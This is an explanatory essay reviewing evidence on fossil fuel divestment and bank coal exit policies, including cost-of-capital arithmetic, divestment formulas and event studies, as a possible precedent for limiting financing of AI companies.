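# Climate finance as a precedent for steering capital away from AI

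## How finance can raise an industry's cost of capital

Since about 2012, campaigners, pension funds, banks and central banks have tried to steer money away from coal, oil and gas. Some sold their shares in fossil fuel companies, and some refused to lend to them. Others joined alliances whose members promise to align their business with net-zero emissions by 2050, and some central banks had lenders estimate what climate change might cost them. Few governments banned new mines, wells or power stations. The campaign is therefore the largest trial so far of whether financiers can slow an industry that governments have restricted lightly or not at all.

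The same question now comes up for artificial intelligence because many of the companies building it need more money than they earn. Reuters, in *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, counted more than $500 billion of AI-related debt issued in 2026 by early December. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes leading laboratories whose building plans would cost far more than their profits. Dan Firger, a climate finance adviser, already holds up climate finance as a model in an ImpactAlpha essay, *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, although he wants investors to engage with AI companies rather than cut them off.

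The climate campaign was enormous, at least as measured by its participants' assets. In 2011, Hampshire College in the United States became the first college to sell its fossil fuel holdings. Quigley, Bugden and Odgers's *Divestment*, a report for the University of Cambridge, tallies 1,195 institutions with combined assets of $14.14 trillion by May 2020. CFA Institute's *A New Focus for Investor Climate Commitments* lists 315 asset managers, with $57 trillion between them, in a single net-zero initiative. The Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, an umbrella group for such initiatives, advertised $130 trillion, but Chatham House cautioned that some of this money would stay in existing assets, presumably including fossil fuels.

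These totals count whole portfolios, so they are a poor guide to how much money moved. Cambridge's endowment, for example, held about £3.5 billion, of which 2.8% (roughly £98 million) was in fossil fuel companies at the end of 2019. The totals already included the university, even though it had ruled out only coal and tar sands.

Studies reach different conclusions about the effects of withholding capital from fossil fuel companies. *The finance perspective on fossil fuel divestment* (Plantinga and Scholtens, 2023) reviewed the research on selling shares and found very small effects on what companies pay for capital and no significant effect on emissions so far. *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change?* (Gosling, Hirt and Gimenes, 2026) drew on workshops with more than 60 large investing institutions and concluded that investors can reinforce government policy but cannot replace it. That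 conclusion rests mostly on the investors' own account of their limits, not on measurement. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) found large effects where banks refused to finance coal. These findings can all be true, because selling a share and refusing a loan affect a company in different ways.

### What a company pays for money

Companies raise outside money as equity or debt. Equity comes from shareholders, who own part of the company. They have a claim on future profits and a vote at the annual meeting, but they aren't promised a fixed sum. Debt comes from lenders, through a bank loan or a bond (a loan split into tradable pieces and sold to many investors), and the company owes interest and repayment whether or not it does well. Shareholders and lenders could both invest elsewhere, so both expect a return that justifies the risk.

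The cost of capital is the yearly return a company must offer shareholders and lenders to get their money. If a company raises half its money from lenders at 6% and half from shareholders who expect 10%, its cost of capital is 8%, ignoring tax.

Managers use that figure as a hurdle for new projects. Say a project costs 100 today and pays 109 in a year. At 8% the financiers want 108 back, there is 1 left over, and the project goes ahead. Now let the lenders ask for 8% and the shareholders for 12%. The hurdle rises to 10%, the financiers want 110, and the company refuses a project it would have accepted the day before, though nothing about the mine or the power station has changed. The usual way to write this is as net present value, the worth today of the future payment minus the outlay:

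- at 8%: 109 / 1.08 − 100 = +0.93, so accept;
- at 10%: 109 / 1.10 − 100 = −0.91, so refuse.

A higher cost of capital reduces the value of distant payments more than that of near ones. Raising it from 8% to 10% takes less than 2% off the present value of a payment due next year, but about 42% off a payment due in thirty years (100 due then is worth 9.94 today at 8% and 5.73 at 10%). Green and Vallee expected coal to be sensitive partly because a typical coal-fired power station runs for decades, so much of its income is far in the future.

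The size of the increase matters just as much. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so an increase of two percentage points is 200 basis points. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen) estimates the effect of share sales at 0.44 basis points, which would raise an 8% hurdle rate to 8.0044% and change the decision on almost no projects.

Selling shares may do little to raise a company's cost of capital because most divestment happens in the secondary market, such as a stock exchange. Investors there trade existing shares and bonds among themselves, so the company neither receives nor loses money. A company raises money only when it sells new shares or bonds, in what is called the primary market, or takes out a new bank loan.

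A secondary-market sale can still affect the company indirectly, through the share price, because new buyers may want a discount. A share that pays 8 a year and trades at 100 returns 8%. If the price has to fall to 80 before anyone will buy the share, the same 8 a year is a return of 10%, and investors who buy new shares from the company will expect 10% too. To raise 2,000, the company must then issue 25 shares instead of 20. Plantinga and Scholtens relate an older argument that buyers want a discount because a smaller group of investors has to bear the whole risk of the shunned industry and wants to be paid for it. The discount will be tiny if plenty of investors remain and shunned shares behave much like other shares.

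### Dearer money and no money

The effects described so far work through the price channel, where money stays available but costs more. Financiers can also work through the quantity channel, where a company cannot get the money at any price. The project that turns 100 into 109 clears an 8% hurdle, but it cannot go ahead if nobody will provide the 100. Plantinga and Scholtens point out that a boycott of newly issued shares can have this result, because a mining project that falls short of its funding may have to be cancelled.

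Withdrawing finance is more likely to raise an industry's cost of capital through bank lending than through the stock market. Shareholders are easy to replace, but a bank knows things about its borrower that outsiders do not, and a new bank has to learn them before it will lend. Green and Vallee give this information gap as a reason why firms find it costly to change banks. They add that loan markets are divided by geography and type of lender, which leaves fewer possible replacements. They open their paper with two remarks by Kevin Ball, finance chief of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal. In 2020 he called the company's banking relationships strong, but by 2023 he found it "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding". An executive's complaint is weak evidence by itself, but he was describing a shortage of funding rather than a higher interest rate.

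In practice the channels overlap, since a high enough price amounts to a refusal. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, said in November 2026 that it planned to avoid further unsecured borrowing at prevailing yields, which Reuters put at around 17.5%. Yields were that high because investors doubted the returns, not because of a campaign.

The distinction also affects what researchers can measure, because a loan that a bank never made has no interest rate. If banks drop the weakest coal companies and keep lending to the strongest, the average rate on coal loans could stay flat or even fall while the industry borrows much less. Researchers who looked only at interest rates would miss this decline, so they also have to check the volume of borrowing.

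### Four conditions

Dearer or scarcer capital is only a means. The aim of the campaigners was less coal, oil and gas, and between a financier's decision and a closed mine lie several steps, any of which can fail. The reasoning in Green and Vallee yields four conditions that every tool must meet:

1. Withdrawal: financiers actually stop supplying money, or supply less of it.
2. No replacement: other financiers do not fill the gap.
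3. Need for outside money: the company cannot simply pay from its own profits.
4. Output response: the company produces less, or builds less, because capital is dearer or scarcer.

A hypothetical example shows how the effect of financiers leaving an industry can quickly shrink. An imagined industry invests 100 a year, 60 from its profits and 40 from outside. Financiers who supply half the outside money leave, taking 20 with them, and others replace 15 of that. If companies trim their dividends by 5 to make up the difference, neither investment nor output falls. Investment would have fallen by a fifth if nobody had replaced the lost money and the companies had no profits to spare.

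Withdrawal of capital is not automatic. A bank can publish a policy with exceptions wide enough to allow most of its existing business, and an investor can sell only what it owns. Publicly listed companies hold only about a quarter of the world's fossil reserves, according to the figure in Plantinga and Scholtens. State-owned companies such as Saudi Aramco and Gazprom account for more than half of oil production, and Quigley and colleagues note that they list few or none of their shares. Some do sell bonds, so a boycott by lenders reaches more of the industry than one by shareholders.

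Sceptics focus on how easily an industry can replace lost funding. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that a profitable project will still find money because plenty of other investors can step in. One test of this outside the climate field is Operation Choke Point, in which the US Department of Justice pressed banks over their dealings with certain lawful but disfavoured trades. Research by Sachdeva and colleagues, which Green and Vallee discuss, found that the affected borrowers replaced their lost loans completely. Green and Vallee attribute this to the small number of banks involved. If most of an industry's lenders leave together, borrowers have fewer alternatives. Replacement therefore depends partly on how many financiers leave, and the number needed to make it difficult differs greatly between a stock market and a loan market.

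The need for outside money varies by industry and from year to year. An oil company in a boom can pay for new drilling from its own earnings, while a developer building a single power station has no earnings yet and must borrow. According to Quigley and colleagues, when fossil fuel companies raise outside money for new investment, they get it mainly from banks and bond buyers and rarely from new shareholders. This again puts lenders in a stronger position than shareholders.

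Output response is the easiest to forget. The cost of capital affects what a company builds next. Once a mine or power station is built, its construction cost can't be recovered, so the owner has reason to run it as long as sales cover fuel, wages and repairs. Pressure on finance should therefore affect new projects before existing production, except where an old plant needs money to refinance its debts or replace worn-out equipment. Even when a company shrinks, it may only be selling operations to other owners. Duchin and colleagues, cited by Green and Vallee, found that firms under environmental pressure sold polluting plants, which polluted as much under their new owners. State-owned oil companies might also pump more to make up for cuts by listed ones, which Quigley and colleagues thought likely in the short term.

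### The tools

Divestment means selling or declining to hold the shares or bonds of a targeted industry. Supporters meant it to restrict capital, but many cared as much or more about stigma. They hoped to turn public opinion against the industry and make climate laws easier to pass, an effect that cost-of-capital figures don't measure.

A bank exit policy is a published rule that limits or ends a bank's finance for a named activity, such as new coal mines. Banks also formed climate alliances. The largest was the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), which ran from 2021 to October 2025. Its members pledged to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. This pledge was looser than an exit policy because it left each bank to decide which loans to refuse.

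The Network of Central Banks and Supervisors for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), founded in 2017, helps the public bodies that oversee banks share methods for judging climate risk. Climate stress tests apply such methods. A supervisor sets out climate scenarios, and banks estimate their losses under each. Both the network and the tests were meant to measure risk rather than restrict lending. They could make fossil fuel loans more expensive only indirectly, if the estimated losses led banks to charge more or supervisors to require banks to hold more capital against defaults.

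### Separating finance from everything else

If coal companies borrow less after their banks adopt exit policies, the policies may be the cause, but there are other possible explanations. Companies may want fewer loans because they have fewer projects worth building. Quigley and colleagues reported in 2020 that wind or solar power had reached cost parity with coal in all major markets, and that most new oil projects were no longer viable at $35 a barrel. Interest rates set by central banks also raise or lower borrowing costs for all companies. And a bank may stop lending to coal companies because its coal clients are already in decline, in which case its exit policy did not cause the fall in lending.

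The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one over the same period. Imagine two groups of coal companies, each borrowing 100 a year. One group's banks adopt exit policies and the other's do not. Afterwards the exposed companies borrow 70 and the unexposed ones 85. A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the policies for a drop of 30. But the unexposed companies lost 15 as well, to weak demand or higher interest rates or whatever else was hitting the whole industry, so the method attributes only the remainder to the policies:

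(70 − 100) − (85 − 100) = −15

The answer is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policies. Researchers prefer to study events that affect borrowers for reasons unrelated to the borrowers. For example, Schindler and Lambert (2025), in *Bad Bank, Bad Luck?*, used 179 failures of US banks between 1990 and 2023 to estimate how losing a lender affects a firm's survival and hiring. An exit policy is harder to study because the bank chooses it with the industry in mind.

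To deal with this, Green and Vallee extended the same logic in two ways. First, they compared the same coal company's borrowing in the same year from banks with strict policies and from banks with weak policies or none. A company that wants less money should borrow less from all its banks, so if the drop comes mainly at the strict ones, the banks are the more likely cause. Second, to find out whether companies made up the loss elsewhere, they sorted companies by the banks they had used in 2009–2013, before the policies existed, and compared companies within the same country and year. This largely removed the effects of local demand, the price of rival fuels and national regulation. The companies with the worst prospects in each country may still have happened to use the banks that later became strict. Green and Vallee found no sign of this in earlier lending trends, which reduces the concern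 but doesn't eliminate it.

Difference-in-differences can also misstate the effect on the industry as a whole. If $10 million of lending moves from exposed companies to unexposed ones, the gap between the groups widens by $20 million, although the industry borrows as much as before. The method would also miss the effect of a campaign that made investors everywhere more wary of fossil fuels, as supporters of divestment hoped, because the cost of capital would rise equally for both groups.

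## Selling fossil fuel shares and the cost of equity

When a college endowment sells its oil shares, the oil company's cost of equity (the return its shareholders require) rises only if the buyer insists on a discount. Most buyers have little reason to ask for a big one. For example, a pension fund with no views on climate change that already owns shares across many industries might buy the endowment's oil shares and sell some bank and software shares to pay for them. This shifts its holdings slightly toward oil. If oil shares mostly rise and fall with the rest of the market, the fund's overall risk barely changes. If they moved independently of the market, the fund would be more exposed to the fortunes of one industry and would want a lower price to compensate.

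### A formula for the discount

Berk and van Binsbergen calculated the size of the discount for a market in which investors care only about the average and variance of their portfolio's return. Variance measures how widely returns scatter around their average, and volatility is its square root. In their model, some investors refuse to own the targeted shares, and everyone else trades freely.

Every share needs an owner. If the targeted firms make up a fraction s of the market, each investor starts out with a fraction s of their wealth in them. Then investors who own a fraction w of all wealth sell. The rest, with 1 − w of the wealth, now own all the targeted shares, which take up s/(1 − w) of their portfolios. The increase is:

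s/(1 − w) − s = s × w/(1 − w)

If the targeted firms are 25% of the market and 2% of the money leaves, everyone else goes from 25% to about 25.5%.

Only part of that increase adds risk. The buyers sold other shares to fund their purchases, so the movements that the two groups of shares have in common cancel out. The remaining variance is σ² × (1 − ρ²), where σ² is the variance of the targeted shares and ρ is their correlation with the others (1 means the two groups move together perfectly, 0 means their movements are unrelated). At a correlation of 0.93, about 14% of the variance remains.

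Investors want payment for that risk at the going rate, A. This is the market premium (the extra return people expect from shares over a safe asset) divided by the variance of the whole market. Multiplying the pieces gives:

rise in required return = [w/(1 − w)] × A × s × σ² × (1 − ρ²)

Berk and van Binsbergen's expression is equivalent, although they write it as the change in the gap between the returns on targeted and other shares. In this simple market, the required return on the other shares does not change, so the whole change in the gap comes from the targeted shares. Berk and van Binsbergen leave out an indirect effect on ordinary market risk, which they show to be small.

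For a worked example, take a premium of 6% and a market volatility of 16%, so that A is 0.06/0.0256, or about 2.34. Let the targeted firms be 25% of the market, with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.93. If 2% of the money leaves:

(0.02/0.98) × 2.34 × 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.135 ≈ 0.000065, or 0.65 basis points

| Share of wealth that divests | Rise in required return | Targeted shares in everyone else's portfolio |
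|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.65 basis points | 25.5% |
| 20% | 8 basis points | 31% |
| 50% | 32 basis points | 50% |
| 80% | 127 basis points | 125% |

The effect on the cost of equity grows slowly at first and then very fast, because each investor who sells adds to the shares that others must hold and leaves fewer investors to hold them.

Berk and van Binsbergen's figure of 0.44 basis points comes from similar inputs. They set w at 2%, the share of mutual fund money in funds that invest by environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria, and s at 27%. They treat the targeted shares as no more volatile than the market, which explains most of the difference from 0.65. When they raise w to 33%, the highest estimate they found from industry groups, they get 10.6 basis points. With a narrower set of targeted firms, whose shares move less closely with the rest, they get 0.79. They conclude that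 socially responsible investors would have to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. With their inputs, a share of 80% gives just under 90 basis points.

Their "dirty" group is arguably too broad. It contains every company in a large US index that fails to qualify for the ethical version, so it behaves like the rest of the market. Fossil fuel shares alone are less correlated with the rest of the market, which increases the effect of selling them, but they are also a smaller group, which reduces it. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 5% of the market, with a volatility of 30% and a correlation of 0.6. The formula then gives a rise in their cost of equity of 1.4 basis points if 2% of the money leaves and 17 if 20% does.

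Another weakness is that some of the remaining investors won't buy the shares being sold. An index fund holds each share in proportion to its market value and doesn't buy more when the price looks good. If half the remaining money is in such funds, the other half has to absorb all the sales, and the effect roughly doubles from 0.65 to about 1.3 basis points, which is still negligible.

The formula is less reliable at the bottom of the table, where investors have 125% of their wealth in targeted shares. To hold that much, they must borrow money or short other shares (sell shares they have borrowed), which few pension funds could do. The remaining buyers would probably want more than 127 basis points. If so, the real threshold is somewhat below 80%, though still far above 2%.

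### A test on index changes

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in share prices, using the FTSE USA 4Good Index, an ethical index. FTSE adds companies when their ESG record improves and drops them when it worsens, and funds that track the index have to buy and sell to match. In data from 2002 to 2021, joining the index raised a share's price by an estimated 0.24%, which they could not distinguish from zero. For a share that pays 8 a year and costs 100, a rise of that size lowers the return from 8% to 7.98%. The average returns of included and excluded companies also hardly differed, though those estimates were imprecise.

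This result supports the formula less strongly than it may seem to. The largest fund following the index managed about $12 billion in 2021, in a US stock market worth $50 trillion. The test shows that moving very little money has very little effect, but nobody has yet tested what happens when half the market divests.

### Earlier boycotts

In the 2012 *Rolling Stone* article that helped start the fossil fuel divestment movement, the activist Bill McKibben named the South African divestment campaign of the 1980s as the one recent case in which anger had forced an industry to change. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan studied that campaign in 1999, and *The effect of Divestment from ESG Exchange Traded Funds*, by Gehricke, Aschakulporn and colleagues, reports that the campaign had no detectable effect on the market value of the targeted companies, mainly because less concerned investors took over the shares.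 The pension fund in the earlier example would have done the same.

The wider evidence on South Africa is more mixed. Dordi and Weber (2019), in *The Impact of Divestment Announcements on the Share Price of Fossil Fuel Stocks*, mention six event studies of the period with conflicting results, which they attribute to differences in design. Those studies examined companies announcing that they were leaving South Africa, rather than shareholders selling their shares in the companies. A flat share price also doesn't refute McKibben's claim that the boycott worked politically.

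Shares in alcohol, tobacco, gambling and weapons are better evidence that shunning a company's shares raises its cost of equity. Hong and Kacperczyk found in 2009, as Gehricke and colleagues report, that neglect by large institutions left such shares undervalued by 15–20%, and that they later earned 3.5% a year more than comparable shares. That is several hundred times the 0.44 basis points in the formula. If shunning alone caused the difference, the formula is badly wrong. But tobacco companies also faced ruinous lawsuits in those years, and investors want a higher return for that risk whatever they think of smoking. A 2022 study by Eccles and colleagues, which included fossil fuel companies among the shunned, found no significant difference in valuation or in the cost of new equity, though the shunned companies paid more for new debt.

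### What a falling share price can show

Most of the evidence that fossil fuel divestment moved markets comes from event studies. These measure a share's abnormal return over the few days around an announcement. The abnormal return is the share's actual return minus the return expected from the movement of the whole market. If it is negative, something particular to the company or its industry lowered the share price.

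A fall like that does not necessarily mean that the cost of equity has risen. The share in the earlier example, which pays 8 a year and costs 100, might drop to 99.1 on the day a famous university pledges to divest. If it dropped because some holders were in a hurry to sell, other investors would buy at the lower price and push it back up within weeks. The company would then suffer only if it issued shares before the price recovered.

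Or perhaps investors now think a carbon tax is closer and expect the share to pay 7.93 a year instead of 8. At 99.1 that is still a return of 8%. The shareholders are poorer, but they require the same return as before and the company's hurdle for new projects hasn't moved. (It may well have fewer projects that clear the hurdle, if the tax comes.)

The cost of equity has risen, by 7 basis points, only if investors still expect profits of 8 a year but now require a return of 8.07%. All three explanations produce the same price drop on the day. An event study that follows the price for longer can weaken the hurried-selling explanation, but it can't separate lower expected profits from a higher required return. Long-run returns are a better guide, because a company with a higher cost of equity should on average give its shareholders higher returns after the initial fall.

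Dordi and Weber studied how the share prices of the 200 oil, gas and coal companies with the largest reserves reacted to 24 events between 2012 and 2015: thirteen divestment pledges, five endorsements by public figures or bodies, and six campaign events. Prices tended to fall in the days around the announcements, and over longer windows the falls were larger after the New York climate march of September 2014. Dordi and Weber read older theory as implying that prices would react directly only if investors holding at least 20% of all managed assets divested together, so they suggest that damage to the industry's reputation contributed to the falls.

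The timing casts some doubt on that reading, because at least five of the 24 events fell between late September and the end of November 2014, when the oil price was collapsing. Dordi and Weber allow for the industry's poor performance before each event, but they compare its shares with a world stock index, so an accelerating slump in the industry would still show up as an effect of divestment.

Gehricke and colleagues tracked actual sales rather than announcements, using the quarterly holdings of 176 ESG exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares and mostly copy an index) from 2013 to 2022. They counted a divestment whenever a fund cut its holding in a company to zero and never bought back in. They found 45,397 divestments in a sample of 12,071 companies.

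When at least one fund left a company in a quarter, the company's share price dipped but had essentially recovered after five quarters. When five funds left in the same quarter, the share price fell 4.45% in the next quarter and about 16% over five quarters. The cost of capital also seemed to respond, rising 0.067% one quarter later for each additional fund that left (6.7 basis points, if the figure is in percentage points). That rise then reversed, and a larger one appeared in the fifth quarter. The cost of equity reacted sooner than the cost of debt.

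If the funds caused all this, the formula is far too pessimistic about coordinated selling, but trouble at the companies probably prompted much of the selling. Gehricke and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why any fund sold. Index funds drop companies that shrink, get into scandals or fail a rating, so when five funds drop the same company in one quarter, something has probably gone wrong there. The long slide in returns also fits bad news better than a higher cost of equity, which should cause a single fall in the share price followed by higher returns. Their cost-of-capital figures come from a data provider's model, not from the terms of actual share issues. The paper is also still a draft, and it covers ESG sales of every kind, not just fossil fuels. Its most useful finding may be that a single fund's exit has no lasting effect.

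### Stigma and politics

Many supporters of divestment would accept nearly everything in the formula but say that it misses the point. Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023) make this argument most carefully in *Voice Through Divestment*. They argue that a pledge matters because of who makes it. An institution such as Harvard or the Vatican may own very few oil shares, but a far larger group of investors watches what it does. Some of them come to share its moral view, and others conclude that an industry the Vatican has disowned is more likely to face hostile laws. Both groups sell their shares to people who don't care, so far more money moves than the institution had invested in the industry.

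In July 2018 Ireland's parliament adopted a law ordering the state investment fund to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies. These holdings were worth €72 million and included 21,350 of Exxon Mobil's 4.256 billion shares. The fund held shares in only 16 of the 40 US companies with the largest fossil fuel reserves, but in the seven days around the law's adoption the 40 together lost $21 billion in value relative to the market. They had lost $31 billion around an earlier parliamentary vote in January 2017.

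Becht and colleagues say it is inconceivable that the expected sales caused losses of that size, and they are surely right. But that doesn't show that the pledge caused the losses in some other way. A drop in the oil price that week would have had the same effect.

Their broader test is more persuasive. They used Twitter to pick 25 days between 2014 and 2021 when talk of fossil fuel divestment spread most widely. Over the three days around each, US companies on the campaign's target list lost an average of 0.9% relative to the market. Other US fossil fuel companies lost 0.4%, and high emitters in other industries, such as cement makers and airlines, lost 0.2%. Hardly anyone had pledged to sell cement shares, so selling pressure can't easily explain that last figure, but a change in what investors expected from governments could.

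Becht and colleagues also ran checks that many event studies lack. On days of heavy Twitter discussion about divestment, 82 US companies with top marks for their climate record, all outside the high-emission industries, showed no significant reaction. On 18 days when Twitter was almost silent about divestment, only one of the groups showed a significant reaction. The researchers also followed prices for a month after the busy days and mostly found no recovery. If none of the 25 falls reversed, they would compound to about a fifth of a targeted company's share price, much more than the formula allows.

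Unfortunately, the finding of no recovery does not hold for US high emitters outside the fossil fuel industry, which regained their losses within the month. These companies were the best evidence for stigma rather than selling pressure.

The dollar losses also look small beside the percentages. The targeted companies together lost $3.5 billion on an average viral day. A 0.9% fall in Exxon Mobil alone, which was worth $354 billion at the end of 2017, would have been $3.2 billion. The biggest companies must therefore have fallen by much less than 0.9%, and the average fall must have come mostly from the smaller ones. In Australia the targeted companies didn't fall, and the other two groups rose. Becht and colleagues wonder whether investors there trusted a powerful fossil fuel lobby to block hostile laws, but they think the sample is too small to tell.

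The choice of days is a more general problem, because people talk about divestment when climate is in the news, and the news itself may frighten investors. A government report or a climate summit could prompt both the tweets and the selling on the same day.

There is less evidence for the political half of the argument. Becht and colleagues show that in the United States viral pledges multiplied from 2014, while states, cities and companies began making net-zero commitments only in 2017. Countries that had made a net-zero commitment by the end of 2021 also had more divestment pledges, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Ireland again fits the pattern. After passing its divestment law, it made a legal commitment to net zero, and in 2021 it passed a climate act that included an end to new licences for oil and gas exploration. The order of events fits the argument, but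 a country whose voters worry about the climate will tend to produce both pledges and laws. Becht and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

The fossil fuel industry treated divestment as potentially harmful. Shell warned in its 2017 annual report that continued divestment could have "a material adverse effect on the price of our securities". Companies list remote dangers in such reports to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence that Shell expected harm. The Independent Petroleum Association of America also paid for a campaign against divestment, which included commissioned research on what divestment would cost university endowments. It was presumably worried about its members' reputation, since an effect of half a basis point would hardly have concerned it.

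If stigma works this way, it mostly does so by making a law more likely. That lowers the profits investors expect from coal and oil. It may also raise the return they require, because they face more transition risk (the risk that climate policy, technology or changing demand cuts the value of high-emission businesses). The outcome then depends on whether governments follow through, and the seller's fame matters far more than the amount of stock sold.

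### Selling or voting

A shareholder who sells also gives up a vote. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that people who sell for moral reasons care more about the company's conduct than the people who buy from them, so divestment tends to leave a company with owners who care less. They would prefer concerned investors to buy shares and vote, or to fund worthwhile projects that nobody else would.

Economists call selling the shares "exit" and keeping them to influence the company "voice". *Exit versus Voice*, a 2022 theoretical paper by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, compares the two. In their account, exit undermines itself because each sale makes the shares cheaper and so more attractive to investors with fewer scruples. Voice does not have this problem. According to Gehricke and colleagues' summary, if most shareholders are socially responsible, they can vote for the outcome that is best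 for society as a whole. If socially responsible shareholders are a minority, they lose the vote, and exit is the only way left to put pressure on the company.

Investors who own a majority of a company have much more influence by voting than by selling. If responsible investors owned 60% of every company, they could vote together to order an oil company to stop exploring. If they sold their shares instead, the company's cost of equity would rise by about 47 basis points, using the inputs of the worked example, and the owners of the other 40% would gain control. If responsible investors owned only 2%, they would lose every vote, and selling would raise the cost of equity by 0.65 basis points.

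A small shareholder can still win a vote by persuading the large ones. The hedge fund Engine No. 1 owned about $40 million of Exxon Mobil shares when it got climate-minded directors elected to its board. Gehricke and colleagues consider this case a poor guide to what ordinary fund managers do when they talk to companies. They cite a review of five studies in which companies complied with between 18% and 60% of shareholders' requests, depending on what was asked and what counted as success.

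Broccardo, Hart and Zingales grant that divestment campaigns can change minds, because they make news repeatedly while a shareholder vote is over in a day. But they worry that a campaign's success may have little to do with the merit of its cause. Becht and colleagues reply that on fossil fuels, the divestment movement is probably closer to the public interest than most shareholders are.

In practice an investor can, to some extent, both sell its shares and keep talking to the companies. The Irish fund had outsourced its voting and its talks with companies to Hermes, a specialist firm that acts for many investors and kept talking to fossil fuel companies after the sale. Hermes no longer had Ireland's votes to use in those talks, but the fund's 21,350 Exxon shares had carried few votes anyway.

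## Bank refusals to finance coal

A coal company has to find another lender if its bank stops financing it, whereas it keeps the money it has raised when a shareholder sells. Between 2014 and 2021, 82 banks published restrictions on coal finance, and Green and Vallee estimate that banks with such policies had previously supplied 60% of the industry's debt. Their study is the best evidence so far that financiers can shrink a fossil fuel business by refusing to finance it, though some of its findings are much firmer than others.

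### What the policies forbid

Few banks with a coal exit policy have stopped dealing with coal companies altogether. Most publish a list of deals they will refuse, and the policy's effect depends heavily on whether the list covers project finance, corporate finance or both. Project finance is a loan for a particular mine or power station, while corporate finance goes to the company as a whole, often to spend as it likes. A bank that refuses only project finance can still lend to a company that uses the money to build a coal power station.

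Britain's Barclays has one of the stricter policies. In 2019 it ended project finance for new coal mines and power stations and for expansions of existing ones. From 2020 it also refused all finance to companies that earned more than half their revenue from thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn. The policy lowered that threshold to 30% from 2025 and 10% from 2030. Japan's MUFG ruled out finance for new coal-fired power stations and for mountaintop-removal mines, where miners blast away a summit to reach the coal. It allowed itself exceptions for power stations, depending on the host country's energy policy, and it did not restrict ordinary corporate loans.

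Other banks also made exceptions. About a quarter of the policies distinguish between new and existing customers, and 30% take account of whether a customer has a plan to move away from coal.

Green and Vallee compared banks' coal policies by listing fourteen hypothetical deals, such as a loan to an existing client for a new coal mine, and working out which ones each bank would have to refuse in each year. A bank's score is the fraction it would have to refuse. MUFG scores 0.14, or two of the fourteen deals. Barclays reaches 0.93, or thirteen deals, once its tightest threshold applies. The average bank with a policy reaches 0.55 when its policy is strictest.

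As of 2020, 69% of the banks with a coal policy would have refused to give an existing client project finance for a new coal-fired power station. Only 15% would have refused a corporate loan to an existing mining client that earned at least a fifth of its revenue from coal.

The score weights all fourteen deals equally, so a bank can earn a decent score by ruling out projects that nobody was proposing to build. Green and Vallee therefore repeated their main test with scores from Reclaim Finance, a campaign group that grades coal policies, and with a measure of how detailed each policy is. The estimated effects were similar or slightly larger.

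Banks mostly kept to their policies. In the 2024 working paper, a bank's coal business (its loans plus the bond sales it arranged) fell by about 31% compared with other banks after it adopted a policy. In updated estimates from September 2024, Green and Vallee found a fall of about 26%. Banks with stricter policies made deeper cuts.

### Measuring a borrower's exposure

A bank's cuts matter to a coal company only if the company depends on that bank. Green and Vallee recorded which banks had lent to each of 486 coal companies or arranged its bonds in 2009–2013. Together, these companies mine about three quarters of the world's coal. For each company, they multiplied each bank's share of the company's borrowing by that bank's score in a given year and added the results.

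Suppose a company did 50% of its borrowing with a bank that now scores 0.8, 30% with a bank that scores 0.2, and 20% with a bank that has no policy. Its exposure is:

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.46

A coal company's exposure to bank policies is zero before any of its lenders has one, and it rises when those lenders tighten their rules, whatever the company itself does. Green and Vallee kept each company's old banking relationships fixed to measure exposure this way. If they had used up-to-date relationships, a company that had lost its strict lenders would look as if it had never depended on them.

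They then asked whether a company's borrowing fell as its exposure rose, compared with companies of similar size in the same country and year.

The exposure figures also put the 60% in perspective, since it counts MUFG and Barclays alike. Even with every policy at its strictest, at least half of the companies had no exposure, and average exposure was only 0.18. European banks adopted the toughest rules, but 54% of the companies are in Asia.

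Sources disagree somewhat about whether the banks with the strictest policies were important to coal companies before they adopted them. Green and Vallee (2023), in *Can Finance Save the World?*, an earlier version of the study, reported that banks with larger coal businesses adopted fewer and weaker policies. Capital & Main's *Dirty Money* similarly observes that most of the strongest policies are at banks with little coal exposure, and that many of the top arrangers of coal finance, often Chinese banks, have held back from adopting them. The 2024 version no longer finds this pattern. Among banks with at least $1 billion of earlier coal finance, a bank's size predicts a strict policy, but coal's share of its lending does not. Both views may be partly right, since coal made up only 8% of lending at the average bank with a policy, but these banks are so big that 8% is a lot of money to a coal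 company.

### Less debt and few replacements

According to the 2024 working paper, a company with one standard deviation more exposure (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average) issued about 20% less debt a year. The September 2024 update lowers this to roughly 15%. The 24% in the 2023 version is a slightly different measure, the effect on the average company with any exposure.

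These percentages are less precise than they look, because companies issued no debt in 44% of the yearly observations. The estimates depend partly on how Green and Vallee fit those zeros onto a percentage scale. They also report the effect in two parts. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure were 5.6% less likely to issue any debt in a given year. When they did issue debt, the amount was about 9% smaller, although that difference could be due to chance. The combined drop is about 14%.

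As expected, the effect was largest among companies with a high share of coal in their business, which cut their debt issuance by about 34% for each standard deviation of exposure, and small companies, which cut theirs by about 36%. But miners cut theirs by 27% and power companies by a statistically insignificant 7%, even though most exit policies restrict power stations more than mines. Green and Vallee suggest that power companies can raise money for other kinds of generation, which the policies usually allow.

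In this study, unlike in most of the evidence on share sales, the borrowers don't seem to have found much replacement money. Exposed companies did not borrow more from banks without a policy, form new banking relationships or sell more shares to make up the difference. Some loans might have been missing from the databases, so Green and Vallee read the official filings of 38 listed US coal companies from 2015 to 2021. They found 41 missing deals worth $11.9 billion, or 1.4% of the total they already had, and none came exclusively from lenders outside the banking system.

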